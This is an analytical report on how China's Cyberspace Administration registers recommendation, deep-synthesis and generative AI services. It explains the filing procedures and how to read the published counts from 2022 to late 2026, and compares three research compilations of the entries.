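# The number of algorithms and AI services filed with China's Cyberspace Administration

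## What must be filed, and how an entry reaches the published list

By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. They had also registered 955 applications with its local offices. Both figures come from the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*.

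A filing (*bei'an*, roughly "putting on record") is a procedure in which a company gives a government office information about a product and receives a number, which the office then publishes. The CAC has collected such filings from online platforms since 2022 and releases them in batches. It lists generative AI services, recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis" algorithms. Recommendation algorithms select, rank or push content to users or assign work to them. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The lists are based on three regulations, and because of how those regulations work, 1,245 is not the number of AI models or AI companies in China.

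### Three rules and one threshold

The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traces them to the Communist Party's alarm at Toutiao, a news app where an algorithm chose the stories, and notes that they never use the term "artificial intelligence". In the English version by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Translation*, the provisions cover five types of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select, filter searches, and dispatch or make decisions. The last type includes the software that assigns orders to delivery drivers. Each entry on the published list of these algorithms is one algorithm, so a platform with a feed, a search box and a trending topics page may well have three entries.

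Filing rules for deep synthesis took effect on 10 January 2023. The definition in the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), as translated in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, includes "question-and-answer dialogues", so chatbots came under a filing duty before China had any rule specifically on generative AI. Companies must file if they offer a deep synthesis service to users or if they are "technical supporters" that supply the technology for one. Each entry again covers an algorithm, but in one of these two roles. In *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a 2023 guide, the law firm Zhong Lun tells companies that play both roles to file the same algorithm twice. A company that buys the technology must file as a provider even if its supplier has already filed.

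The third rule, the interim measures on generative AI services, took effect on 15 August 2023. It applies to services that generate content for the public in mainland China, including those offered through a programming interface (API). Article 17, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires providers above a certain threshold to carry out a security assessment and to file their algorithms under the 2022 provisions. It mentions no other filing. The CAC nevertheless cites the measures as the basis for a separate procedure, generative AI service filing, which practitioners often call "large model filing". This procedure produces the list with 1,245 entries, each of which is a service as the provider offers it to users.

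Two overviews from the law firm Han Kun show how far practice has moved from the wording of the measures. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, August 2023) described the core duties as algorithm filing and a security assessment. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, April 2026) listed the duties under the same measures as a security assessment and "generative AI service filing or registration".

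Under all three rules, a provider's duty to file depends on whether its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from a 2018 regulation on security assessments. DigiChina's *Translation* of that regulation lists covered services, including forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos, streaming, information sharing and mini-apps. The second part of the definition, which the lawyers Wang and Yang quote in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity.

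Wang and Yang report that the test is interpreted broadly in practice, and they advise companies to assume that it may cover almost any information service open to the public. That could include a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, even though it is not obviously a forum. The definition sets no minimum number of users, so a small start-up can owe the same filing as Tencent. China's newer rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026, do have user thresholds. Xie and colleagues list one million registered users, or 100,000 monthly active users, among the triggers for a security assessment.

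### One chatbot on its way to the list

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to open a chatbot to the public. It must make two filings, and it might start with the one for the algorithm.

That filing goes through the CAC's national online system. Officials first check the company. Once they approve it, the company can enter the algorithm and then the product that uses it. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local firms from Guangzhou's Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, lists four documents: a signed undertaking, a statement on who in the company is responsible for algorithm security, a self-assessment report, and the text the company proposes to publish. According to Zhong Lun, the self-assessment describes the algorithm's workflow, data and model, how staff can intervene, and the risks and controls. A deep synthesis provider also has to explain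 how it governs content, labels what it generates and debunks rumours.

The best outside account of the filing form is *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022), a Carnegie Endowment commentary. It describes the fields shown in screenshots from the system's user manual, which anyone could download. On one page, filers enter the name and source of every data set used in training, both open-source and self-built, and state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. On another, they upload the self-assessment as a PDF.

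Very little of this comes out at the other end. The public version of a filing in the first batch, from August 2022, was usually a single page with six short answers. For the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, the description amounts to this:

(search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Sheehan and Du remark that an observer who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed as much. It would also be hard to tell from such a formulaic description whether the algorithm is AI at all. The public text is vague because the company drafts it, and Zhong Lun advises clients to write it so that it meets the requirement without giving away trade secrets.

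Sheehan and Du found no sign that the 2022 rule gave the Chinese state access to companies' code, as some commentators had thought. Their evidence is limited, since a manual shows which fields a form contains but not what companies write in them, and this one has no screenshots of the sections on "algorithm strategy" and risk prevention. They also cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. All this concerns algorithm filing as it stood in 2022, whereas the second filing lets officials use the model.

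The second filing starts with a security self-assessment by the company. The standard now in force is GB/T 45654-2025, on basic safety requirements for generative AI services. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, the authorities issued it on 25 April 2025 and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Before that, companies worked from a February 2024 technical document with almost the same title. The vendor Tech Jacks Solutions says the current standard lists 31 categories of safety risk, sets a 5% threshold for contaminated training data and sets a minimum of 10,000 entries for the provider's keyword library. The vendor also classes the standard as recommended, which is what the "T" in its number stands for, but companies probably have little room to ignore it because the filing papers require similar material.

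Those papers go to the provincial office of the CAC. The Guangzhou bureau lists the filing form, the assessment report, the user agreement and privacy policy, the rules for annotating training data, the blocked keywords and the test questions. The company must also provide test accounts with and without its extra layer of content moderation, so that officials can compare the filtered chatbot with the underlying model.

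The provincial office reads the documents and tests the chatbot. If the chatbot fails, the company revises the documents or, in the guide's words, adjusts the model's capabilities, and submits again. If it passes, the province sends the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and runs its own technical review. A company that fails at this stage must restart the filing. One that passes receives a filing number, and its chatbot appears in the next update of the list. The regulator keeps the keywords, the test questions and the assessment report.

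### Calling a model that someone else has filed

Most companies with an AI feature use another developer's model, sending it their users' requests through an API and showing the answers in their own app. The CAC has a lighter procedure for these companies, called registration (*dengji*), which local offices handle. In the CAC's wording, it applies to applications or functions that directly call the capabilities of an already filed model. The Guangzhou bureau exempts registrants from the security assessment report but not the other paperwork, and they receive a "launch number" instead of a filing number. The reasoning seems to be that officials have already tested the model. Neither text specifies how far a company can retrain a filed model before it is no longer calling it "directly".

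The guide and the notice differ on who handles registration. Guangzhou's guide gives one list of steps for both filing and registration, ending with review in Beijing, whereas the CAC's notice assigns registration to the local offices alone. The notice is the better source because it comes from the body in charge and is newer than most accounts of the procedure.

It is now easy to see how one piece of technology can land on several lists. Say the Guangzhou company also sells access to its model, and a travel company uses it to build a trip planner. If both products meet the public-opinion threshold, and both companies follow Zhong Lun's advice, the result looks like this:

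| Who files | Procedure | What the entry stands for | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, as service provider | Algorithm filing | The chatbot's algorithm | Deep synthesis list |
| Developer, as technical supporter | Algorithm filing | The same algorithm | Deep synthesis list |
| Developer | Generative AI service filing | The chatbot | Generative AI services list |
| Travel company, as service provider | Algorithm filing | The algorithm behind the trip planner | Deep synthesis list |
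| Travel company | Application registration | The trip planner | Local registrations |

That makes five entries from one model. If the travel company also ranks hotels for its users, it may have to file a sixth, on the recommendation list. The example is a maximum, not an average. Zhong Lun's advice predates registration, and some companies that register an application may never file an algorithm for it. But the written rules make these duties separate, and they don't exempt a company from one because it has met another.

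### Notification or licence

Chinese administrative practice distinguishes *bei'an*, by which a company notifies the state, from *xuke*, a licence without which it may not act. Whether the CAC's filings are only notifications, as the name *bei'an* suggests, has been disputed from early on. The answer determines whether the counts reflect companies that have notified the state or companies that it has approved.

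The text of the 2022 provisions suggests that filing is a notification rather than a permit. Under Article 24, in the translation by Toner and colleagues, a provider files within ten working days of providing the service, so it may launch first. Under Article 25, the authorities "grant filing within 30 working days" if the materials are complete, and incomplete materials are the only ground for refusal that the article names. The generative AI measures adopt this procedure by reference. Article 23 of those measures treats permits separately, requiring one where "laws and administrative regulations" do. The measures themselves are a rule issued by seven government departments, not a law or an administrative regulation.

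Lawyers who take clients through the process describe something closer to an approval requirement. Zhong Lun tells developers of generative AI that they must complete the algorithm filing before they enter the market, which is stricter than Article 24, and warns that it can take more than two months of revisions and resubmissions. That delay doesn't by itself show that filing works as an approval, because thirty working days are already six weeks, and they run only from the point at which the papers are complete. An official who keeps finding the papers incomplete can hold up a product without refusing it, but this also happens with many ordinary notifications.

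App stores add to the pressure, because the deep synthesis rules require them to check for filings. Xie and Zhao report that on 31 July 2023 a leading store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT because they lacked the necessary permits. The one permit the store named comes from the industry ministry, not the CAC, which weakens the removals as evidence that stores enforce the filing rules.

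Generative AI service filing is a licence in everything but name. Two levels of government test the product, and either can reject it for what the model does, even if the paperwork is complete. The Guangzhou guide even calls the procedure "launch filing". Algorithm filing is closer to notification, though an official may send the form back. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, an article on the 2022 provisions in the social science edition of the Nanjing Institute of Technology's journal, finds that the legal nature of algorithm filing is contested. Liu proposes treating it as an "administrative fact", roughly an act of record-keeping that does not itself grant or remove a right. This would suit algorithm filing reasonably well, but it would be hard to apply to a chatbot that must pass two rounds of tests. Neither the 2023 measures nor the Guangzhou guide sets a deadline for those tests.

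## The official counts, 2022 to late 2026

The generative AI counts are the easiest to follow, because the CAC now issues a notice about every two months with the number of new entries and a running total. It publishes the algorithms in separate lists, so getting a total means adding up the lists, and the sizes of many of them are hard to find. In the tables below, "missing" marks a figure that was not found, though the CAC may have published it.

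### Recommendation algorithms

The first list came out more than five months after the 2022 provisions took effect.

| Published | New entries | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2022 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 April 2023 | 39 | 69 at most from these two lists |
| Any other date | missing | missing |

The CAC's first list contained 30 algorithms, according to *Published Algorithm List in the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's online database of digital regulation. The entry also says the CAC planned to keep updating the list. The 30 algorithms came from 24 companies and all powered consumer services, according to the law firm Linklaters in *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed*.

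Digital Policy Alert has one later list, of 39 algorithms. The total of 69 counts all 39 as new, which they probably were, but there may have been other lists in between.

The database has no recommendation algorithm lists after April 2023. It includes deep synthesis lists up to October 2026, so it would probably have picked up at least some later recommendation lists if the CAC had kept issuing them. Their absence is weak evidence that publication stopped, but no evidence that filing did, since the 2022 provisions remain in force. There is no usable total for recommendation algorithms in 2026.

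### Deep synthesis algorithms

The CAC has published 19 batches of deep synthesis algorithms. Figures in italics are calculated from other figures.

| Batch | Published | New entries | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 June 2023 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 1 September 2023 | missing | missing |
| 3 | 5 January 2024 | missing (*239* together with batch 2) | *280* |
| 4 | 18 February 2024 | 266 | 546 |
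| 5 | 11 April 2024 | 394 | *940* |
| 6 | 12 June 2024 | 492 | *1,432* |
| 7 | 5 August 2024 | 487 | *1,919* |
| 8 | 1 November 2024 | missing | missing |
| 9 | 20 December 2024 | missing | missing |
| 10 | 12 March 2025 | missing | missing |
| 11 | 19 May 2025 | missing | missing |
| 12 | 14 July 2025 | missing | missing |
| 13 | 11 September 2025 | missing | missing |
| 14 | 6 November 2025 | missing | missing |
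| 15 | 7 January 2026 | missing | missing |
| 16 | 12 March 2026 | missing | missing |
| 17 | 6 May 2026 | missing | missing |
| 18 | 17 July 2026 | missing | missing |
| 19 | 30 October 2026 | missing | missing |

The dates are from the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. The batch sizes are from Feng's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*, a South China Morning Post article about the seventh batch, except for the combined size of the second and third batches, which is deduced. China Money Network's *China’s Tech Giants Lead Among 546 Registered AI Algorithms* gives a total of 546 since June 2023. If, as seems likely, that total covers the first four batches, subtracting the 307 in the first and fourth leaves 239 for the second and third combined.

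An outside compilation, described in the next section, held 3,234 records in April 2025, after the tenth batch and before the eleventh. Subtracting the 1,919 entries in the first seven batches leaves 1,315 for the next three, an average of about 438. This fits well with the sizes of the fifth, sixth and seventh batches, but it is a weak check because, with three sizes unknown, any total between roughly 3,100 and 3,400 would have looked just as reasonable.

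Adding 438 for each of the nine batches since then gives an unreliable estimate of about 7,000 for October 2026. The four consecutive batches with known sizes range from 266 to 492, and there is no reason to expect later ones to stay within that range.

Batch sizes also mislead about pace, because the intervals between batches vary from about six weeks to 18. Feng described the seventh batch as the second largest so far, which sounds like a slight slowdown after the sixth. But the sixth came 62 days after the batch before it and the seventh only 54 days. Per week, the fourth to seventh batches work out at roughly 42, 52, 56 and 63 entries, so the pace was still rising. (This treats the time between two publication dates as the period that a batch covers, which may not be exactly right.)

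Press reports use several names for the deep synthesis list. TechNode's *China's cyberspace administration launches register for AI services* (2023) described the first 41 entries as "41 companies". Feng wrote about deepfake algorithms, and China Money Network called the 546 entries generative AI algorithms. The official count of 64 generative AI services for December 2023 comes from a different list, so it does not contradict the 546 figure. The deep synthesis list included large language models from the first batch, and Zhong Lun tells companies that they need not distinguish deep synthesis from generative technology when they file an algorithm.

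### Generative AI services and registered applications

The next table puts filings and registrations side by side because the CAC announces them in the same notices. Italics again mark calculated figures.

| Period | Notice published | New filings | Total filings | New registrations | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To December 2023 | missing | 64 | 64 | missing | missing |
| January–August 2024 | missing | *124* | 188 | missing | missing |
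| September–December 2024 | missing | *114* | 302 | missing | *105* |
| January–March 2025 | 8 April 2025 | *44* | 346 | missing | missing |
| April–June 2025 | 11 July 2025 | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| July–August 2025 | 10 September 2025 | missing | *538* | missing | *271* |
| September–October 2025 | 11 November 2025 | 73 | 611 | 35 | 306 |
| November–December 2025 | missing | *137* | 748 | *129* | 435 |
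| January–February 2026 | 17 March 2026 | 48 | *796* | 46 | *481* |
| March–April 2026 | 13 May 2026 | 72 | *868* | 49 | *530* |
| May–June 2026 | 10 July 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 14 September 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

The three oldest totals come from a CAC report on 2024, which *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) summarised for China Daily. Because these snapshots come from a later report, the first rows don't match individual notices. The CAC keeps the list on a page dated 2 April 2024, but the number of services on it that day is missing.

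Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) gives the total for March 2025, and a news flash, GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025), gives the figures for that autumn. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued recorded information on generative artificial intelligence services* gives the publication dates. Providers completed 192 filings between April and August 2025, but it is unclear how many belong to each of the two notices.

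Digital Policy Alert also logged the first two notices of 2026, for January and February and for March and April, in separate entries titled *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. The financial news outlet Yicai carried the next two in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The last row is from the CAC's notice of 20 November.

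The official figures for 2025 are 446 new filings and 330 new registrations. These agree with the rest of the series, since subtracting the five sets of 2026 additions from the October totals gives exactly 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. A few days before the year ended, the CAC put the number of filed products at over 700, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025).

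### How fast the totals are growing

| Period | Filings per month | Registrations per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | missing |
| 2025 | 37 | 28 |
| January–October 2025 | 31 | 20 |
| January–October 2026 | 50 | 52 |

In the first ten months of 2026, filings were up by about 60% on the same months of 2025, and registrations were more than two and a half times as high. Measured against all of 2025, filings rose by about a third and registrations nearly doubled. This comparison is less fair because it includes a rush at the end of 2025, while the corresponding months of 2026 are not in the data yet. November and December 2025 brought in 137 filings, the most in any two-month period in the table, and 129 registrations, nearly 40% of that year's registrations.

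However, the 2026 average obscures an increase that began in May. From January to April, providers completed about 30 filings and 24 registrations a month. From May to October, they completed about 63 filings and 71 registrations a month. Possible reasons, discussed later, include changes in enforcement and in the market.

The filing total's percentage growth has slowed, as is normal for a total that began near zero. The total nearly quintupled in 2024. In 2025 it grew to about two and a half times its size at the start of the year, and in the first ten months of 2026 it rose by two thirds. From 1 November 2025 to 31 October 2026, the number of filed services doubled, from 611 to 1,245, while the number of registered applications tripled, from 306 to 955.

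In July and August 2026, new registrations exceeded new filings for the first time that year, by 133 to 124. The gap widened in September and October, to 224 registrations and 133 filings. Total filings still exceed total registrations, but the difference fell from 390 at the end of June to 290 at the end of October.

Beijing may account for much of the last jump. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) lists, among its related headlines, a Beijing announcement of 106 newly registered services, made the day before the national notice. If all of them were registered in September and October, Beijing supplied nearly half of the 224, but the headline doesn't give the period, so some may belong to November. Either way, one local office working through its pending cases can change the national figure considerably, so a single two-month period is weak evidence of a trend.

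### Reading the dates

A service appears in the national total some time after it completes its filing. The CAC published its 2025 and 2026 notices, where the dates are known, 8 to 20 days after the end of the period they covered. An individual company can wait much longer. For example, a chatbot that completed its filing on 1 September 2026 didn't enter the published national total until 20 November, 80 days later. These delays don't include the time that officials spent on the application.

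Local offices often publish sooner than the CAC. Shanghai's put out five announcements between 16 July and 9 September 2026, three on registrations and two on filings, while the CAC was still preparing its notice for July and August. Yicai's *北京：新增20款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) puts Beijing's total at 279 filings by 19 August, about a quarter of the 1,112 filings nationwide at the end of the month. The share is approximate because the two totals are 12 days apart. Adding recent local announcements to the latest national total risks counting some services twice.

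These notices also cover periods of different lengths, so their totals are not directly comparable. The CAC's first notice of 2025 listed 44 new filings over three months, and its first notice of 2026 listed 48 over two. The monthly average rose from about 15 to 24.

The CAC sometimes announces a group of services separately from its regular notices. On 15 July 2026 it published the filings of seven generative AI services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, as reported in Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Its regular notice for July and August listed 124 new filings, including seven phone services that are almost certainly the same ones. The total rose by exactly 124, from 988 to 1,112, so adding the July announcement to the regular notices gives a total that is seven too high.

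### Services that have closed

The generative AI measures, as quoted in the Guangzhou guide, require providers to file changes and cancellations as well as new algorithms. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* describes the same duty for deep synthesis providers and their technical supporters.

The CAC's generative AI totals show no sign of cancellations. In its latest notice, the CAC reported one changed record and no withdrawn ones. Each filing total equals the previous total plus new filings (988 + 124 = 1,112, and 1,112 + 133 = 1,245). The registration totals, which rose from 598 to 731 to 955, are also consistent with the additions. Nothing has been removed from either total since June, and the year-end figures rule out net removals earlier in 2026 or during 2025.

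At least one of the more than a thousand AI products very likely closed in that time, so the CAC probably counts every completed filing without subtracting services that shut down, whether or not their providers report it. The notice uses the word *leiji*, "cumulatively", which fits this reading. So 1,245 is the number of services that had ever completed a filing by 31 October 2026. The number still running is probably lower, but the totals don't show by how much.

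Changes to existing records create a smaller problem. In November 2026, Yicai reported in a headline that Apple Intelligence had completed filing for two more settings, tablets and laptops. It is unclear from the headline whether the CAC treats such an addition as a change to an existing record, which leaves the total the same, or counts each setting as a new service, which gives one product several entries.

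### Why the lists should not be added together

AISpeech, a Chinese company that makes voice assistants for cars and household devices, is a good example. An article on Sina's technology site, *思必驰多方言混合识别算法通过国家网信办备案* (2026), which reads like a company press release, celebrates its tenth deep synthesis filing. The new algorithm recognises speech in Mandarin and more than ten dialects. The other nine cover:

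- a large language model
- speech recognition
- speech synthesis
- translation
- voice cloning
- voice conversion
- task-oriented dialogue
- digital humans
- the coordination of several AI agents

AISpeech has also completed a generative AI service filing for its language model, DFM-2. The company calls the two filings together a "dual filing", and both appear to cover the same model.

Adding the lists would therefore give AISpeech eleven items. One is probably the same language model filed twice, once as an algorithm and once as a service. The others are separate algorithms but not separate products. A driver who asks for directions in Sichuanese could use the dialect recogniser, dialogue algorithm, speech synthesiser and language model within a few seconds, and would think of them as one voice assistant.

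The same overlap should run through the whole generative AI list because providers must make both filings. In principle, each of the 1,245 services has at least one counterpart on the deep synthesis list. For spring 2025, adding the 3,234 compiled algorithm records to the 346 filed services gives 3,580. If all 346 services had also filed their algorithms, this sum overcounts products by at least 346. The overcount could be larger because some products, like AISpeech's, have several entries on the deep synthesis list.

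Filings and registrations overlap less. Their total on 31 October 2026, 2,200, is a defensible rough count of the generative AI products that had gone through either procedure, although a product could appear twice if its owner registered it and later replaced someone else's model with its own. The total is far too high as a count of models, because the 955 registered applications run on models that other entries already cover.

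## What researchers found by compiling the entries

The CAC releases its algorithm lists in batches, as Word files, and offers no way to search across them, as Pi, Li and Singh (2026) note in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*. Anyone who wants to know which companies file the most, or where they are based, has to merge the files first. At least three groups of researchers have done so.

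### Three compilations

The fullest analysis is Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, by Kendra Schaefer, with data up to April 2025. Schaefer combined the deep synthesis and generative AI lists in one spreadsheet and added information that the CAC doesn't publish, including each product's sector and whether its owner has state ties. DeepSeek's model chose a sector for every entry, and Schaefer reviewed 500 of its choices, about one in seven. Schaefer identified state ties by running batch queries on Chinese state databases and checked a sample of the results. Schaefer found the model's sorting fairly accurate but gives no error rate, and calls the results preliminary.

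The spreadsheet has 3,739 entries under 2,353 company names. Many of those names are subsidiaries, so Schaefer guesses that about 2,000 separate companies are involved. Of the entries, 3,234 come from the deep synthesis list and 505 are what Schaefer labels generative AI services.

Those 505 are filings and registrations combined. MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) gives 439 filings and 233 registrations by 30 June 2025, including 93 filings and 74 registrations added since the end of March. Subtracting these leaves 346 filings and 159 registrations at the end of March, which total 505. Nearly a third of the 505 "services" are therefore registered applications.

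*China's AI Landscape*, Qian's article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, uses more than 6,000 records and sorts the generative AI ones into two groups. "Development" covers models that a company trained from scratch or fine-tuned from an open-source model. "Deployment" covers products that call a Chinese model through an API or run an open-source model unchanged. The two groups roughly match filing and registration, respectively. Qian uses the deep synthesis records only to look at leading developers, so the article's regional and ownership findings describe services and applications, whereas Schaefer's mostly describe algorithms.

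| | Trivium China | Qian | Pi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | April 2025 | November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Entries | 3,739 | over 6,000 | 5,822 |
| Recommendation algorithms | no | no | yes |
| Deep synthesis algorithms | yes | yes, for leading developers | yes |
| Generative AI filings and registrations | yes | yes | apparently not |
| Share of top five provinces | nearly 80% | over 80% | missing |

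The sizes are consistent with each other. Pi and colleagues class 87.3% of their entries as generative AI services or technical support for them. That comes to about 5,080 entries, close to what the deep synthesis list should have held by then. Adding the 917 filings and registrations completed by the end of October 2025 gives about 6,000, the size of Qian's dataset.

The remaining 12.7%, or about 740 entries, should be recommendation algorithms. Digital Policy Alert's database has only 69 of these, from two lists, so the CAC must have published more lists of recommendation algorithms after April 2023.

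### Where the entries come from

Beijing had 1,060 of Trivium China's entries, followed by Guangdong with 735, Shanghai with 616, Zhejiang with 381 and Jiangsu with 186. Together they made up nearly 80% of the total. Qian finds the same five in the lead, with over 80%. Qian's generative AI dataset builds partly on Schaefer's, and both come from the same official lists, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

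Beijing's share has hardly changed since. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* gives 163 filed services on 11 November 2025. Its *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) gives a breakdown of 201 in early January, and Beijing Daily reported 279 on 19 August. These figures are 27%, 27% and 25% of the national totals nearest in date. The city claimed 30% in January, perhaps because it used an older national total.

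Registrations are spread differently. Beijing had 147 in early January, about a third of the national total. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services taking total to 211* (2026) covers Shanghai up to 3 August, and Yicai lists 13 more on 31 August, bringing the city's total to 224, or about 31% of registrations nationwide. A Yicai headline gives only 47 for Guangdong by 20 April, about 9% of the national total, although the province came second in Schaefer's table. Local offices handle registration, so the gap may reflect differences between the offices as much as differences between the companies.

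Local government payments also distort the geographic distribution of filings. Qian reports that dozens of cities in the five leading provinces pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (roughly $70,000 to $715,000) per filing. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. These payments give companies with offices in two cities an obvious reason to file in the one that pays more, and those with only one model a reason to file it early. Nobody seems to have estimated how many entries exist because of the payments.

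### State and foreign owners

Schaefer links about 834 entries, or 22%, to the state, using a broad definition that covers wholly state-owned enterprises, university companies, affiliates of state media, and even private companies in which a state fund holds a small stake. Huawei and ByteDance count as private. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, a newsletter summary of the study, misreports this finding as state-owned enterprises accounting for 22% of the tools.

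Schaefer's breakdown for state telecoms companies contains an error. The total is given as 75 entries, but the figures for China Mobile (41), China Telecom (38) and China Unicom (6) add up to 85. Qian's counts are much lower, with three models for China Mobile and five for China Telecom, probably mainly because Qian counts models while Schaefer's figures include every ringtone generator and voice assistant with an algorithm filing.

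Schaefer and Qian both conclude that private companies lead and that state-owned enterprises mostly apply AI to their own industries. PetroChina, for instance, developed its Kunlun model for oil and gas with China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek. Among the deployed products, Qian found five medical assistants from public hospitals and seven customer service assistants from state-controlled banks. They differ somewhat on research institutes. Schaefer attributes at least 30 entries to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates and considers some of that work cutting-edge, whereas Qian sees state bodies in general as secondary players.

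Thirteen foreign multinationals had 19 of the entries, or 0.5%. Canva, the Australian design company, had five and was the only one offering its technology to other businesses. The rest added AI to something they already sold, as IKEA did with a shopping assistant. Mercedes-Benz and Apple have since completed generative AI service filings, and Qian's data include Tesla. The foreign share may have risen, but it would take dozens of such cases to move it far from 0.5%.

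### What a company's entries say about its models

Alibaba and its affiliate Ant had 66 entries in April 2025, more than any other group. The number of entries is a poor measure of a company's capability. DeepSeek, which earlier that year had released the model that made it famous abroad, had only three, while Kingsoft, an office software company, had 11.

A group with many apps and subsidiaries files often, whatever the quality of its models. Alibaba's entries, for example, include a customer service chatbot for the shopping site Tmall, a tool that writes up meetings in the workplace app DingTalk, a helper for restaurants on the delivery platform Ele.me and a dance video generator.

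Even the ranking depends on who does the counting:

| Company | Trivium China, April 2025 | Pi and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and Ant | 66 | not in top five |
| Tencent | 52 | 33 |
| Baidu | 24 | 19 |
| ByteDance | 20 | 23 |
| SenseTime | 19 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 2 |

The later dataset is larger and includes recommendation algorithms, yet most of its company figures are lower, and Alibaba has dropped out of the top five. This is probably because Pi and colleagues count the legal entity named in each entry, while Schaefer combines each company's subsidiaries. Leaving out the generative AI services list would also lower the figures a little.

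Pi and colleagues find that 76% of the 3,787 entities in their data have a single entry, and infer that most participants are small. But having a single entry doesn't show that an entity is small, since HP and IKEA each had one in Schaefer's data.

Schaefer tries to pick out the more advanced developers by using the entries for business customers, of which there were 1,104 from roughly 650 companies. Schaefer reasons that a company with a serious model will probably sell access to it, while one with only a consumer app is probably using someone else's. This is a sensible first filter, but it also includes companies that fine-tuned an open model and sell access to the result.

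### The 971 "large models"

The words "large model" appear in 971 of Schaefer's entries. Schaefer imagines that most of these models are lightly fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, rather than separately trained models.

That was a guess, but Beijing's figures for January 2026 give it some support. Beijing Municipal Government describes 92 of the city's 201 filed models as independently developed and 109 as fine-tuned from models that had already completed a filing. More than half of the city's entries therefore started from another filed model, even though this is the list that outsiders most often read as a list of China's own models. For example, the municipal government celebrated Mercedes-Benz's filing as a foreign company's large model, but also says that it uses Skylark, a model from Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video platform. The share of fine-tuned models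 may well be higher elsewhere, since so many leading developers are in Beijing.

Double counting lowers the number further, since one model can account for two or three of the 971.

The count can also miss models. A search for "large model" would miss MathGPT, filed by the education company TAL, if the phrase doesn't appear elsewhere in the entry. The count also leaves out new versions. Qian notes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share one entry in the generative AI list, and that few developers have filed again after an update. The 971 therefore can't be used as an upper or lower limit on the number of models that Chinese companies have trained.

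### From core models to applications?

Schaefer's main conclusion is that in spring 2025 Chinese companies were still competing over core technology. DeepSeek classified 1,114 entries as multimedia and 939 as general-purpose AI, together about 54% of the total. Education came next with 222, followed by healthcare with 203 and e-commerce with 151, while agriculture had 11. Schaefer takes this to mean that big companies would rather build their own tools than depend on a rival's, and predicts that competition will move to applications once a few models have won. The data should then show fewer new foundational entries and far more sector-specific ones.

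The 54% is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the entries come from the deep synthesis list, and that term covers so much multimedia that a large multimedia category was almost guaranteed. DeepSeek also had to choose one label per entry, so a speech generator would probably go under multimedia even if its main customers were hospitals.

Schaefer treats both categories as foundational because other products can build on them, but they include face-swapping apps and voice changers. Gradient Flow goes further and calls over half of the entries "foundation models", a term normally reserved for large models that can serve many purposes. Qian treats much the same kind of product as commercial. All four of the big technology companies in Qian's analysis offer virtual humans, which Qian links to the market for livestream hosts. Whether China's AI companies were competing over core models or selling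 applications in 2025 depends partly on how one classifies products such as virtual shop assistants.

Later figures fit half of Schaefer's prediction, in that more companies are clearly building products on models that have already completed a filing. Registered applications grew sixfold between March 2025 and October 2026, from 159 to 955, while filed services grew 3.6-fold.

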